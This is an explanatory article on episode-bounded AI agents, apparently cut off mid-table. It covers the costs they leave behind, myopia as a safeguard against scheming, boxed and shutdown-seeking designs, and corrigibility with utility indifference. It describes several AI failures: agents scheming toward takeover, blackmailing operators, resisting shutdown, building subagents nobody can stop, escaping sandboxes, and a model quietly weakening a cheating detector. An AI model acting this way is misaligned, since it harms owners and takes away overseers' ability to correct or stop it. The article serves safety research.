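# Delayed harms and unfinished commitments left behind by agents that optimise only within an episode

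## How an agent with a bounded episode leaves costs behind

An episode-bounded agent is an artificial agent that chooses its actions only for their effect on a score covering a limited stretch of time, called the episode. Such an agent can do its task well and still leave people worse off, because some effects of its actions arrive after the scoring has stopped. For example, a machine may break down for lack of maintenance, a program may keep running up bills, or a customer may wait for goods that nobody is going to send. AI safety researchers are interested in these agents both because an agent with nothing to gain after its episode has no motive to scheme for the long run and because it has no motive to clean up the problems it leaves behind.

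### Rewards, returns and the end of an episode

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, gives the usual definitions. The agent is whatever learns and decides, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step the agent picks an action, and the environment answers with a new situation and a reward, which is a single number. Many tasks break naturally into separate runs, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each run is an episode with a final step, T, and the return is the sum of the rewards up to that step:

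G = R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T)

The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The agent's horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards. An episode's length, T, can vary. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a chatbot, whose conversations vary in length depending on the user's replies and the chatbot's own choices. If T is fixed and known in advance, the task is a finite-horizon problem.

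The textbook has two conventions for what comes after step T. One treats the end of an episode as entry into a state that leads only to itself and always gives zero reward, so the rewards add up to the same total whether the sum stops at T or runs to infinity. The other is a reset, in which the next episode starts independently of how the last one ended. Both conventions work for a board game, because a finished game has no aftermath, the word used here for everything that happens in the world after the episode or the shutdown. An agent trained in a simulated workshop would find the machines as good as new at the start of every episode, however it had treated them. A real workshop isn't reset, so its owner gets the machines back in the condition the agent left them.

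### Why later harm carries no weight

Two actions can lead to the same rewards up to step T, with the same probabilities, but to quite different worlds afterwards. An agent that maximises the expected return from R(1) to R(T) has no reason to prefer either, so its choice depends on how its program breaks ties. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, define an agent that maximises reward only within the current episode, and they let it break ties arbitrarily. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, break ties lexicographically, roughly in alphabetical order. Under that rule, the way a programmer labelled the actions could determine whether the owner suffers a large loss.

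Exact ties are rare, and the more important case is when carelessness saves a little. Suppose an action saves an amount s within the episode and causes a loss L after it. If the agent gives the aftermath a weight w, it values the action at s − wL. A large enough loss will deter the agent if w is above zero, but if w = 0, even the smallest saving within the episode outweighs any later harm.

The argument holds only if the harm doesn't change any reward up to step T. If an inspector checks the machine at step 10 and deducts points for neglect, the neglect lowers the agent's reward within the episode, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. The agent must also know, or have learned, roughly when the episode ends. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a toy problem. The agent starts in a place where staying put gives a reward of 0. It can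 jump to a second place for a reward of 1, but it can't leave, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. With a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to wait until the last one and then jump. An agent that can tell how much time is left learns this plan, while one that can't does best by never jumping.

They saw much the same in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for travelling forward. The version that knew the time left learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance, which they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. In both cases, the agent that knew the time left earned a higher return but ended in a worse position.

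Training on bounded episodes may not produce agents of this kind. As Carlsmith points out in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins over ten minutes could still learn to pursue gold coins over all time.

### A machine, a monitor and a delivery

Suppose an agent runs a machine for an episode of ten steps, and its score is what the machine earns for its owner in that time. The machine earns 1 per step. Servicing it takes one step, during which it earns nothing. Without service, the machine fails at step 15, which costs the owner 20. The agent scores 10 if it skips the service and 9 if it doesn't, so it skips. The agent gains 1, but the owner ends up with 10 − 20 = −10 instead of 9, which is 19 worse off. The agent would make the same choice if the failure cost 20,000, because the failure happens after the episode ends and doesn't affect its score.

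Skipping is sometimes the right choice. If the owner lost only 0.6 from the failure, the owner would also want the agent to keep working. The owner and the agent disagree once the later loss exceeds what it takes to prevent it.

The neglected service is a deferred cost, which the agent could have paid within the episode but leaves for others to pay later. It is also a latent risk, a hazard that arises within the episode but does its harm only in the aftermath. An owner who learns at step 11 that the machine has not been serviced can arrange a service, which costs 1 if the price is the same as it was for the agent, while an owner who learns nothing pays 20. Most of the loss in the example therefore occurs because the owner isn't told, and if writing a note would take up a step, an episode-bounded agent has no more reason to leave one than to do the service. A latent risk may also never cause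 harm. If the machine had a one in twenty chance of failing, the expected loss would be 1, the same as the cost of the service, and most owners would never find out that they had run the risk.

Now suppose the agent has also started a monitoring program, and the owner loses 0.5 a step until someone stops it. Stopping it would again take one step. The agent scores 10 by letting it run and 9 by stopping it at the end, so it lets it run. After two steps of the aftermath, the owner has lost as much as the agent would have lost by stopping the program. If the owner notices it at the end of step 30, the loss in the aftermath is 10, and if nobody notices, the loss has no limit. This is a lingering process, a program, machine or scheduled job that keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. The neglected machine fails once and causes a fixed loss, but the loss from the monitoring program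 grows until someone acts, so it depends on the length of the aftermath as much as on anything the agent did.

In the last case, a customer offers 3 at step 9 for a delivery that is due at step 12 and will cost 2, so the owner stands to gain 1. The agent adds 1 to its score if it sets the 2 aside before its episode ends, but 3 if it takes the money and does nothing further. Then, at step 12, either the owner pays the 2 or the customer, who has already paid, goes without the delivery. The delivery is an open commitment, meaning a promise, debt or half-done job that others rely on and that comes due in the aftermath.

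Open commitments carry a danger that the other two cases lack, because the agent has no reason to consider what it is promising. Accepting the order would still raise the score by 3 if the delivery were going to cost 200, and an owner who kept the promise would lose 197. An agent that accepts every prepaid order will therefore accept some that lose money.

In the delivery example, the customer can prevent this by holding back the 3 until the agent has irrevocably paid for the delivery. The agent then has to choose between adding 1 and adding nothing, so it arranges the delivery. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how agents might come to look beyond their episodes, has a similar case as its running example. An AI earns reward each day for the stamps it collects that day, and someone offers it stamps today on condition that it can credibly ensure payment tomorrow. To get the stamps, the AI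 has to make sure that tomorrow's money will be there. An episode-bounded agent keeps its promises when it has to prove in advance that it will. It breaks promises that people take on trust whenever keeping them would lower its reward for the episode, and much ordinary business depends on such promises.

An agent that neglects all three matters scores 13, and one that attends to them scores 9. If the monitor runs to step 30 and the owner makes the delivery, the neglectful agent leaves its owner with 13 − 20 − 10 − 2 = −19, and the careful one leaves its owner with 9. These figures leave out what the monitor uses during the episode, which is the same in both cases. Neglect therefore raises the agent's score by 4 but leaves the owner 28 worse off.

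The design of the reward can strengthen an agent's incentive to leave costs behind. The textbook mentions a common scheme for teaching a robot to escape from a maze, in which the robot loses 1 for every step it takes before it gets out. This encourages speed, as the designers intend, but it also penalises any step the robot might spend closing a gate behind it.

### Three sources of the indifference

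In the cases so far, the agent ignores what happens after the episode because the sum of its rewards stops at T. This is the simplest cause of its indifference, and the one Pardo and colleagues describe when they write that under a fixed time limit the agent's objective "does not go beyond the time limit". A designer can remove this cause by moving T later or abolishing it. In the machine example, if the episode lasted fifteen steps and the agent were penalised for the breakdown, it would service the machine but still leave the monitor running at the end.

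A longer horizon does not help if the agent's goal concerns only its own observations. Ring and Orseau study agents modelled on AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that learns about its environment only through its observations. They give their agents access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it. Three of the four types of agent they consider would use the box: one that seeks reward, one that seeks a goal stated in terms of observations, and one that tries to predict its next observation. The fourth, which seeks knowledge, would not. Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three are "not inherently interested in the environment".

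Such an agent gives no weight to harm it never senses, whether the harm occurs during the episode or after it. If the machine broke at step 8 in a building where the agent had no sensors, the agent would get the same score as if the machine had kept running, unless a person saw the damage and lowered the reward.

An agent that has been shut down observes none of the costs that arise later. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define an agent's death as the point after which it receives no more observations or rewards. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) follows the same convention, so if an agent dies after two steps, rewards in the next two steps add nothing to its value. An agent with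 a horizon of a thousand steps that is switched off at step 10 therefore has no more reason to service the machine than an agent with a horizon of ten.

Counting everything after the end as zero can give an agent a reason to stop early or late, if it can influence when it stops. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative, since zero is then the best score available. An agent that loses points at every step would therefore score better by finishing early, whatever state it left things in. The zero is also optional. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that when a hypothesis predicts only the beginning of a history, treating the missing remainder as total ignorance is as natural as treating it as death. Under either reading, though,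 the missing part consists of the agent's own inputs and doesn't include the state of the owner's workshop.

The remedy for this blindness is to define the agent's goal in terms of the state of the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes agents whose utility depends on variables in a learned model of their environment. It argues that these agents will not delude themselves, because they need accurate observations to estimate those variables. Such an agent could in principle take account of a breakdown at step 15 that it would never observe. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue about the limits of the AIXI design, favours the same approach but adds that defining the utility function people actually want remains a hard problem. A goal about the world may also cover only the episode. An agent could value the true state of the machine up to step 10 and give no weight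 to its state at step 15.

Discounting is the remaining source. Many tasks have no natural final step, so the designer keeps the sum of rewards finite by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. A loss k steps from now then counts at γᵏ of its size. Suppose the agent in the example has no final step, its reward includes the owner's loss, and its last chance to service the machine is at step 10, five steps before the breakdown. With γ = 0.5, the loss of 20 counts as 20/32, or about 0.63, which is less than the service's cost of 1, so the agent skips the service. With γ = 0.6, the loss counts as about 1.56, so the agent does the service. The agent switches between the two choices at a γ of about 0.55.

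A large enough harm can still influence an agent that discounts future rewards, but not one whose sum stops before the harm occurs. If the breakdown carried a penalty of 40, the agent with γ = 0.5 would do the service after all. This influence shrinks quickly with delay. With the same discount factor, a harm twenty steps away must be more than a million times as large as the saving to change the agent's choice. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, just as it would in an episode lasting a single step. Murphy connects the two cases by interpreting a discount factor of γ as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each next step. Under that interpretation, an agent that discounts steeply acts as though its episode is likely to end soon.

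### Indifference and the wish to do harm

None of these agents places any value on the machine breaking, so it takes less to change their behaviour than it would if they did. A bonus of 1.1 for servicing the machine would raise the episode-bounded agent's score for doing so to 10.1, and it would do the service. An agent that counts a tenth of the owner's loss as its own gain would get 2 from the breakdown, so it would service the machine only for a bonus of more than 3. It would also give up a step of its own earnings to sabotage a machine in good order, which an indifferent agent would never do.

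Once the episode is over, an indifferent agent has no reason to obstruct repairs. The owner can service the machine at step 11 or stop the monitor at step 12 without affecting the agent's score, which is already final. The agent is then corrigible, meaning disposed to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown by the people in charge. During the episode, however, an owner who switches the agent off after step 6 takes away four steps of earnings, which gives the agent that much reason to prevent the shutdown.

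Cohen and colleagues open their paper by warning that a system cleverer than people in every domain and indifferent to their concerns would endanger humanity, "just as we threaten many species despite no ill will". Their own proposal for a safe agent also relies on indifference, but of a different kind. The system in the warning has aims in the outside world and treats people as obstacles to them, whereas their agent works in a sealed room and has collected all its reward for the episode before it can affect anything outside.

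One of four responses to the problems that episode-bounded agents leave behind starts from that design and accepts the agent's indifference as a safeguard, because an agent that gains nothing from the aftermath has no reason to seek power over it. A second response is to require an abort, a shutdown that stops the agent and every process it has started, including its subagents, which are the other agents or automated systems it has created or set to work. A third is to subtract an impact penalty from the agent's score, based on how far it has moved the world from a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) is meant to cover even the disruption of processes that take several steps to complete. The fourth is to have the agent or its overseer put a value on what follows the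 episode. Pardo and colleagues do something similar when they train a robot in short episodes and add to each return an estimate of what the final state is still worth.

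## The case for an agent that ignores what follows its episode

The owner in the ten-step example loses money because the agent gives no weight to anything after step 10. For the same reason, the agent has nothing to gain from a plan whose reward comes at step 11. Some researchers therefore think this limit is worth keeping, despite the harms it leaves behind.

### What a bounded agent has no reason to do

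*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares two kinds of model that score well in training. A schemer seeks a high score because it expects this to bring power later, for itself or for other AIs. The other kind wants only the reward for the current episode. Suppose that no AI could seize control of its own reward process within the next six months. A schemer would still have a reason to start preparing a takeover at once, but a model of the second kind whose episodes are shorter than six months would have no reason to prepare one or help with one. If it could earn reward by exposing other AIs' takeover plans, it would have a reason to do so.

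The bound also limits how many resources are worth acquiring. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time can always use more metal, but one that has to make between three and five paperclips before five o'clock today can get nearly all the value available to it without taking anything from anyone. Carlsmith adds that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest resource use, since an agent told to solve a maths problem correctly might use huge amounts of computing power to check its answer repeatedly.

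Training also changes a model after the episode, so a model that cares about later episodes has a reason to influence how training changes it. It could behave well during training to keep its goals from changing, or avoid trying things that training would reinforce. *Non-myopia stories* mentions both, along with the danger that AIs set to debate each other repeatedly could start to cooperate. A model that cares only about the current episode gains nothing from any of these behaviours.

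A model that cares only about reward within its episode is also easier to test. Developers can put it in an episode where bad behaviour earns reward, truthfully tell it so, and see what it does. A schemer might pass up the reward because it has more to gain by waiting. Carlsmith makes the same point about hidden abilities. If developers want to know whether such a model can hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen, they can reward it for doing so, and it has no reason to pretend it can't.

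Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) extends the argument to a wider family of models that aim to do well in training and evaluation. Many of them would take little to satisfy. Copies of the same model would often have different aims, since each wants reward for its own actions. Developers would probably notice their misbehaviour early, because most of these models have to act soon to get what they want.

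The remaining harms are side effects. Carlsmith compares two kinds of software written for a supervisor who can't read code. One is written to impress the supervisor and may be full of bugs, while the other is written to embezzle money without the supervisor noticing. A weak supervisor can miss both problems, but only the second was designed to do harm. Bugs left by neglect also don't adapt when people try to fix them. This is a good reason to think side effects are easier to repair than the harm from a deliberate plan. But it doesn't limit how large side effects can be, and it helps little if the first sign of harm is damage that nobody can undo.

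The argument weakens as episodes get longer. A model trained on month-long episodes has a reason to support any attempt to seize the reward process if it would succeed within the month. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests shortening the horizon instead, since a model that cares only about the reward for a single action may be less likely to attempt a takeover than one that cares about a whole episode. If developers sometimes edit the rewards for old episodes, a model might learn to want the number in the database never to change, which would give it a goal with no end date. Even a firmly bounded agent may resist being shut down before its episode ends. Redwood Research also expects that a sufficiently capable model would eventually find taking control the most reliable way to get even a small reward.

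### The sealed room

Cohen and colleagues try to close the last of these gaps with a physical barrier. Their agent, BoMAI (for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer with no connection to the outside, in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets 0 for every remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit. The next episode begins only when an operator comes back and starts it.

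The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then every reward for the episode is fixed, so nothing that happens outside can raise the agent's score. The agent could still have an incentive to seek power inside the room, for example over what the operator types, but it would have no use for an army or a bank account.

The argument so far is about how the world works, but an agent acts on what it believes. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a belief that would undo the argument. The agent might suppose that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. An agent that believed the first would have reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes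 the memory.

The solution is to give a low prior weight (the credence a hypothesis gets before any evidence) to hypotheses in which the agent's reward depends on what the operator will do after leaving. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts observations and rewards. The program has unlimited memory for computing what happens between episodes but only ℓ cells for computing what happens during one, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a program that needs twenty extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. A program that predicts a reward from what the operator will do after leaving must compute that before the episode ends, which takes cells that a program can do without if it treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

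The theorem calls a hypothesis benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on anything the agent's actions cause outside the room. It shows that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles on benign hypotheses for good approaches 1. The proof has three steps:

1. The agent's favoured hypothesis eventually becomes accurate about the consequences of the actions it takes.
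2. With a small enough β, the agent will probably stop favouring any hypothesis that needs more memory than the true one.
3. By assumption, every accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one, so only benign ones are left.

The first step also assumes that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the set of hypotheses so large that nobody could run the algorithm. The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

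The argument depends mostly on the assumption about memory, and there is little evidence for it. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), compares ten simulated tasks with the smallest neural network that performed above the median on each. Larger tasks generally needed wider networks. But two walking tasks with the same 24-dimensional state needed widths of 400 and 1,600, so difficulty seems to matter as well as size. The paper presents the comparison as preliminary and notes that the relevant test would add an outside world to a task that a network can already model.

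The result also holds only in the limit. For the period before the agent's behaviour settles, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it will learn early that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

### What leaves the room

The proof covers what the agent aims at, but not what happens after the operator leaves with an answer and acts on it. Suppose the operator asks for the design of a water pump, finds the answer convincing and gives full reward. If the pump poisons the water five years later, the agent's score is unaffected, so it had no reason to choose a safer design that was slightly harder to explain. An agent can therefore be "benign" in the theorem's sense and still cause a great deal of harm. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen awarded prizes for comments on the design. The winners included Wei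 Dai's objection to the term "benign", another comment by Dai about a plausible dangerous side effect, and one by Paul Christiano on the difference between answers that look good and answers that are good.

Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent is rewarded for convincing solutions, which are correct only as far as the operator can tell. They don't consider a wrong but convincing answer dangerous, so they think people can keep adjusting the setup until it works. They add that this approach would not work for a failure that threatened humanity's existence. If a solution turns out to be faulty, the operators can ask in the next episode for the best argument against the new proposal, which makes them better judges. This is reasonable for faults that appear soon and that people survive, but a latent risk may not appear until people have acted on many more answers of the same kind.

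They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the damage afterwards. Their main reply is that the operator can defeat any threat by doing nothing once outside, since the agent can act there only through the operator. This works against threats, because a threat has no effect unless the operator notices it, but it doesn't address a hazard in an answer that the operator trusts.

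The 2021 version describes two variants meant to produce correct answers. In one, two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the operator reads the agent's text and then gives the probability of some event, and the agent scores well if the operator's forecasts prove accurate. Either variant might expose a false claim about the pump, but neither gives the agent a reason to mention a later harm that no question or forecast covers.

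The same weakness affects ordinary work outside a sealed room. Redwood Research regards it as the main near-term danger from models that want to score well, because they try to do well only where someone might check. It worries that, because much AI safety research is hard to check, developers could end up with a large body of work that looks sound but isn't.

### An agent whose goal is to be off

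An agent that wants only to be switched off is the extreme case of an agent that ignores what follows its episode. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building such agents and putting obstacles between them and the off switch. The switch might be in a safe with a cryptographic lock, which people would open in exchange for useful work. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off, so the goal works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

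The proposal also deals with a problem that affects many goals, which is that an AI can never be completely certain it has achieved them. An AI told to make at least a thousand paperclips always has some reason to make more or to count them again, whereas one that has succeeded in shutting down can do nothing further. Any excessive precautions would have to come before the shutdown, and Goldstein and Robinson discuss several. An AI that expected only one attempt might try to disempower people first, though Goldstein and Robinson think a straightforward attempt would usually be more reliable, since people might block the more ambitious plan. An AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with much of the population. One that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none was still running.

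Some of the harm could continue after the agent shuts down. If the shutdown is only temporary, the AI might first set up cyber defences that keep running while it is off, to stop people from disabling it permanently. It might also create subagents to get its work done faster, and those might not seek shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an AI designing subagents would want them to be safe, much as human designers do. But an agent that wants only to be off has no reason to care what its subagents do after it shuts down.

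Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, starts from similar worries that the AI might blow up the world, launch other AIs to make sure it stays off, or delay while it arranges favourable conditions. He wants it to shut down quickly and "gracefully", with little effect on anything else. His design has two nested sandboxes, enclosures that restrict what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any AI capable enough to worry about can escape it and reach a simple off button just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible.

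Conitzer also considers an AI that works in complete isolation, with people reading its results only after it is off. Those results might still be designed to trick people into restarting it outside the sandbox. An AI that cares only about what happens while it is running seems to have no reason to do this, but it might suspect that someone is reading the results before it is switched off. In another of his scenarios, the AI does good work for years and people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. It then finds a way to switch itself off, which would leave a commitment to a whole society unfinished.

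He sketches a proof that the scheme would prevent dangerous AIs from ever existing, and calls its assumptions "rather strong". The proof assumes that every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is enough to escape the inner sandbox, that people test an AI at that weaker level before building anything stronger, that this AI presses the button immediately, and that people then stop. Even if all of this held, the proof would have little bearing on the mess an ordinary, less capable agent leaves. The useful part of the proposal for that problem is the use of shutdown as an incentive. An owner who grants shutdown only after the machine is serviced and the monitor is off gives the agent a reason to do both, though the owner can insist only on tasks they know about.

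### Whether training produces bounded agents

All of this assumes that developers can build an agent that ignores consequences beyond the point they intend. Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural unit that developers reward and call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can depend on anything that happens more than six months after an action, so the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months. It could be much shorter, but developers can't assume that it matches the unit they chose.

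Carlsmith illustrates the difference with experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020). Each day is an episode in which an agent can either take a reward of 1 or give 10 to the next day's agent. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely, learned to take the 1, as expected of agents that ignore later episodes. Some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, learned to give almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm was supposed to ignore later episodes. The training method can therefore extend an agent's effective horizon without anyone intending it.

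A second layer of selection can also favour agents that optimise beyond their episode. *Non-myopia stories* describes a hypothetical case in which training updates a hundred stamp-collecting AIs every ten days, and developers replace the fifty worst with copies of the fifty best every fifty days. The updates favour collecting stamps now, but the copying favours any AI that gave up some stamps early to have more later. Developers who adjust their training setup and keep the versions that work best may be applying a weaker form of the same selection.

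The essay describes several other routes to long-term goals. "Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today", and training may favour simple goals. A model that imitates a person may take on that person's long-term aims, and one whose reward reflects an overseer's estimate of later effects may learn to pursue those effects. The most worrying route starts with an AI that wants only blue stamps and scores badly because it doesn't collect the others. If it came to care about the distant future, it would have a reason to collect every colour during training and return to blue stamps later. Its score would rise, so training could push it towards long-term concern even though no reward depends on the distant future. A commenter ranked simplicity as the most likely route and selection across episodes second, and the essay's author found this ranking reasonable.

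Carlsmith thinks training on episodes that last a month or a year makes a model somewhat more likely to care about what happens after the episode, because it gets used to reasoning about distant consequences, though he calls part of this a hazy intuition. He also points out that nobody can train a model on many year-long attempts to raise a company's profits. Developers may instead reward short-term behaviour that looks good for the long term, in which case they are trying to produce a model that cares about what happens after its episode.

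Recent evidence doesn't settle whether reward-seeking models will look beyond the episode. A 2026 essay, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, gives a 55% chance that near-future reward-seeking models will seek reward only within the episode, 25% that they will look beyond it and hide this during training, and 20% that they will look beyond it without hiding it. These are one team's judgements. The essay argues that models may start out looking beyond the episode, because the text they learn from describes an AI as a single entity with one name rather than as many separate runs. Its main example is a model that researchers had built to cheat for reward. When they asked it to write a detector for such cheating, it quietly made the detector worse, although nobody was going to use the detector in that episode. The essay calls this weak evidence, since the behaviour didn't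 arise in normal training.

Whether training narrows a model's concern to its own episode depends on whether episodes affect one another. If they do, a model that helps a copy in another episode can lose reward in its own, so training discourages this. If episodes are completely separate, caring about other episodes barely reduces the model's reward, so training does little to remove that concern. Isolating episodes makes each one look safely bounded, but it could therefore let a wider concern survive.

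A model that cares only about its current episode after training can still acquire longer-term goals in use. Redwood Research describes how one copy of a model might pick up an ambitious goal, perhaps because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and pass it on to other copies through memory files or shared code. Copies that care only about the present have less reason to spread their goals, so the long-term goals would tend to spread more widely. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, researchers at Apollo Research still treat whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align at all as an open question. They think the case for concern is strongest for models that please their overseers now in order to achieve something else later.

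If the bound fails, the owner loses the protection against long schemes and may get nothing in return. A model that wants reward in all future episodes would service the machine if it expected to be running it next week, but it would still leave the monitor on and the customer waiting unless someone lowered its later rewards for doing so. While the bound holds, the owner is safe from such schemes but still has to deal with the breakdown, the monitor left on and the waiting customer.

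## The case that shutdown must reach everything the agent has started

The owner could stop the agent and its monitoring program with a single command if the agent had built the program to obey that command. Requiring an abort therefore constrains the agent while it is still working, because it must make sure people can stop everything it starts. This usually takes extra effort, so the agent needs a reason to do it. The best-known attempt to give it one removes the agent's motive to fight over its off switch, but also removes any motive to make its creations stoppable.

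### A button, two goals and five requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask in *Corrigibility* how to build a capable AI system that has no incentive to resist correction. A corrigible system would accept correction, not deceive its programmers, and repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It would also preserve people's ability to shut it down, even as it created new subsystems or rewrote its own code.

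"Corrigibility" reduces the problem to a case that can be analysed mathematically, an agent with a shutdown button. Giving a simple program such a button is easy, but a sufficiently capable agent could disable the shutdown code, block the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build new agents that have no button.

In their model, the agent first takes an action, a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂. It knows how likely a press is after each possible first action, and it picks the one with the best expected result, taking into account what it will do at the last step whether or not the button is pressed. Anything the agent builds before the programmers decide is part of a₁.

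The agent has two goals, each in the form of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. U_N describes its normal job. It is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, so it may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. U_S describes a proper shutdown. The paper takes U_S as given but calls this unrealistic, since it is hard to say what an agent should do about, for example, a half-finished building. The task is to combine the two into a single function, U, that meets five requirements, or desiderata:

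1. If the programmers press the button, U gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Without the fourth requirement, an agent could switch off its own hardware while a fleet of machines it had programmed kept working. U_S must therefore depend on both a₂, the agent's response to the button, and a₁, the earlier action, in which it may have built something that nobody can stop. Carey and Everitt (2023) make this explicit in *Human Control* by treating the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events. The shutdown is complete only when every subagent has stopped too, so an agent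 may decide to obey and still fail because of something it built earlier.

The requirement covers successors because an agent might hand its work to a new version of itself. Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that a corrigible agent has little value if it replaces itself with a more capable one that resists correction. Nayebi (2025) calls the requirement "corrigible progeny" in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*.

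The agent may still build anything, provided it obeys shutdown commands. In the earlier example, this requirement covers the monitoring program but not the neglected machine or the customer waiting for a delivery. Whether the agent has to deal with those depends on U_S.

### Balancing the two goals

The obvious way to combine the goals is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 100 from its normal work and 0 from shutting down, and thinks there is a 50% chance of a press. Its expected utility is 50. If keeping people away from the button would reduce the utility of its normal work by 10 but cut the chance of a press to 10%, its expected utility would rise to 0.9 × 90 = 81, so the agent would do it.

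Raising the value of shutdown creates the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 200, the agent starts with an expected utility of 150. It can increase this to 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 200 = 189 by spending 10 to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to shut it down.

Neither incentive arises if both cases are worth 100. But the programmers would have to know in advance how much the agent could achieve, and that changes as it works. An agent that wins a lottery suddenly has more to lose from a shutdown. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed making the agent calculate the balance itself, an approach known as utility indifference. In the paper's version, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does, where the correction f is:

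f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

Here E[U_N | no press] is the value the agent expects from its normal goal, given its first action and that nobody presses the button. Adding this term compensates the agent for everything it would lose by shutting down. Subtracting the other term removes whatever it expects to get from the shutdown goal.

To see the effect, take any first action and write N for its expected normal value without a press, S for its expected shutdown value after a press, and p for the chance of a press. The agent expects:

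- without a press: N
- after a press: S + (N − S) = N
- overall: (1 − p)N + pN = N

Both p and S have dropped out. Because p has gone, the agent won't give up any normal value to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down after a press, because a₁ has already fixed the correction, and adding a fixed number to every option doesn't change which is best. After a press, the agent therefore takes the last action that is best under U_S. At the first step, it behaves exactly like an agent that cares only about U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button.

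*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains this with a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. Before the toss, the attendant adds money to the blue box until it matches the red one. The player should put all $100 in the red box, since any money they put in the blue box is wasted. The blue box corresponds to the shutdown case, and an agent with this correction, called a compensated agent, has no reason to put anything into it.

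The agent still has some interest in the button, because N is an average over the cases in which nobody presses it, and the agent can influence which cases those are. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches has an expected value of 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the only cases without a press are those with heads, so its expected value rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might solve this. Otherwise, such an agent would tend to arrange its own shutdown when its work had gone badly, which is when there is likely to be the most to put right.

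### Machinery that nobody can stop

The disappearance of S is harder to repair. In the paper's example, an agent starts a construction project in which software controls all the heavy machinery. The agent will write this software, and could make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the button. But that takes time and computing power that it could use for construction.

Suppose machinery that obeys the stop command has a normal value of 100 and a shutdown value of 0. Machinery that ignores the command is slightly cheaper to produce, so its normal value is 101, but its shutdown value is −1000 because it keeps working after someone presses the shutdown button.

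| | Obeys the stop command | Ignores the stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value, without a press | 100 | 101 |
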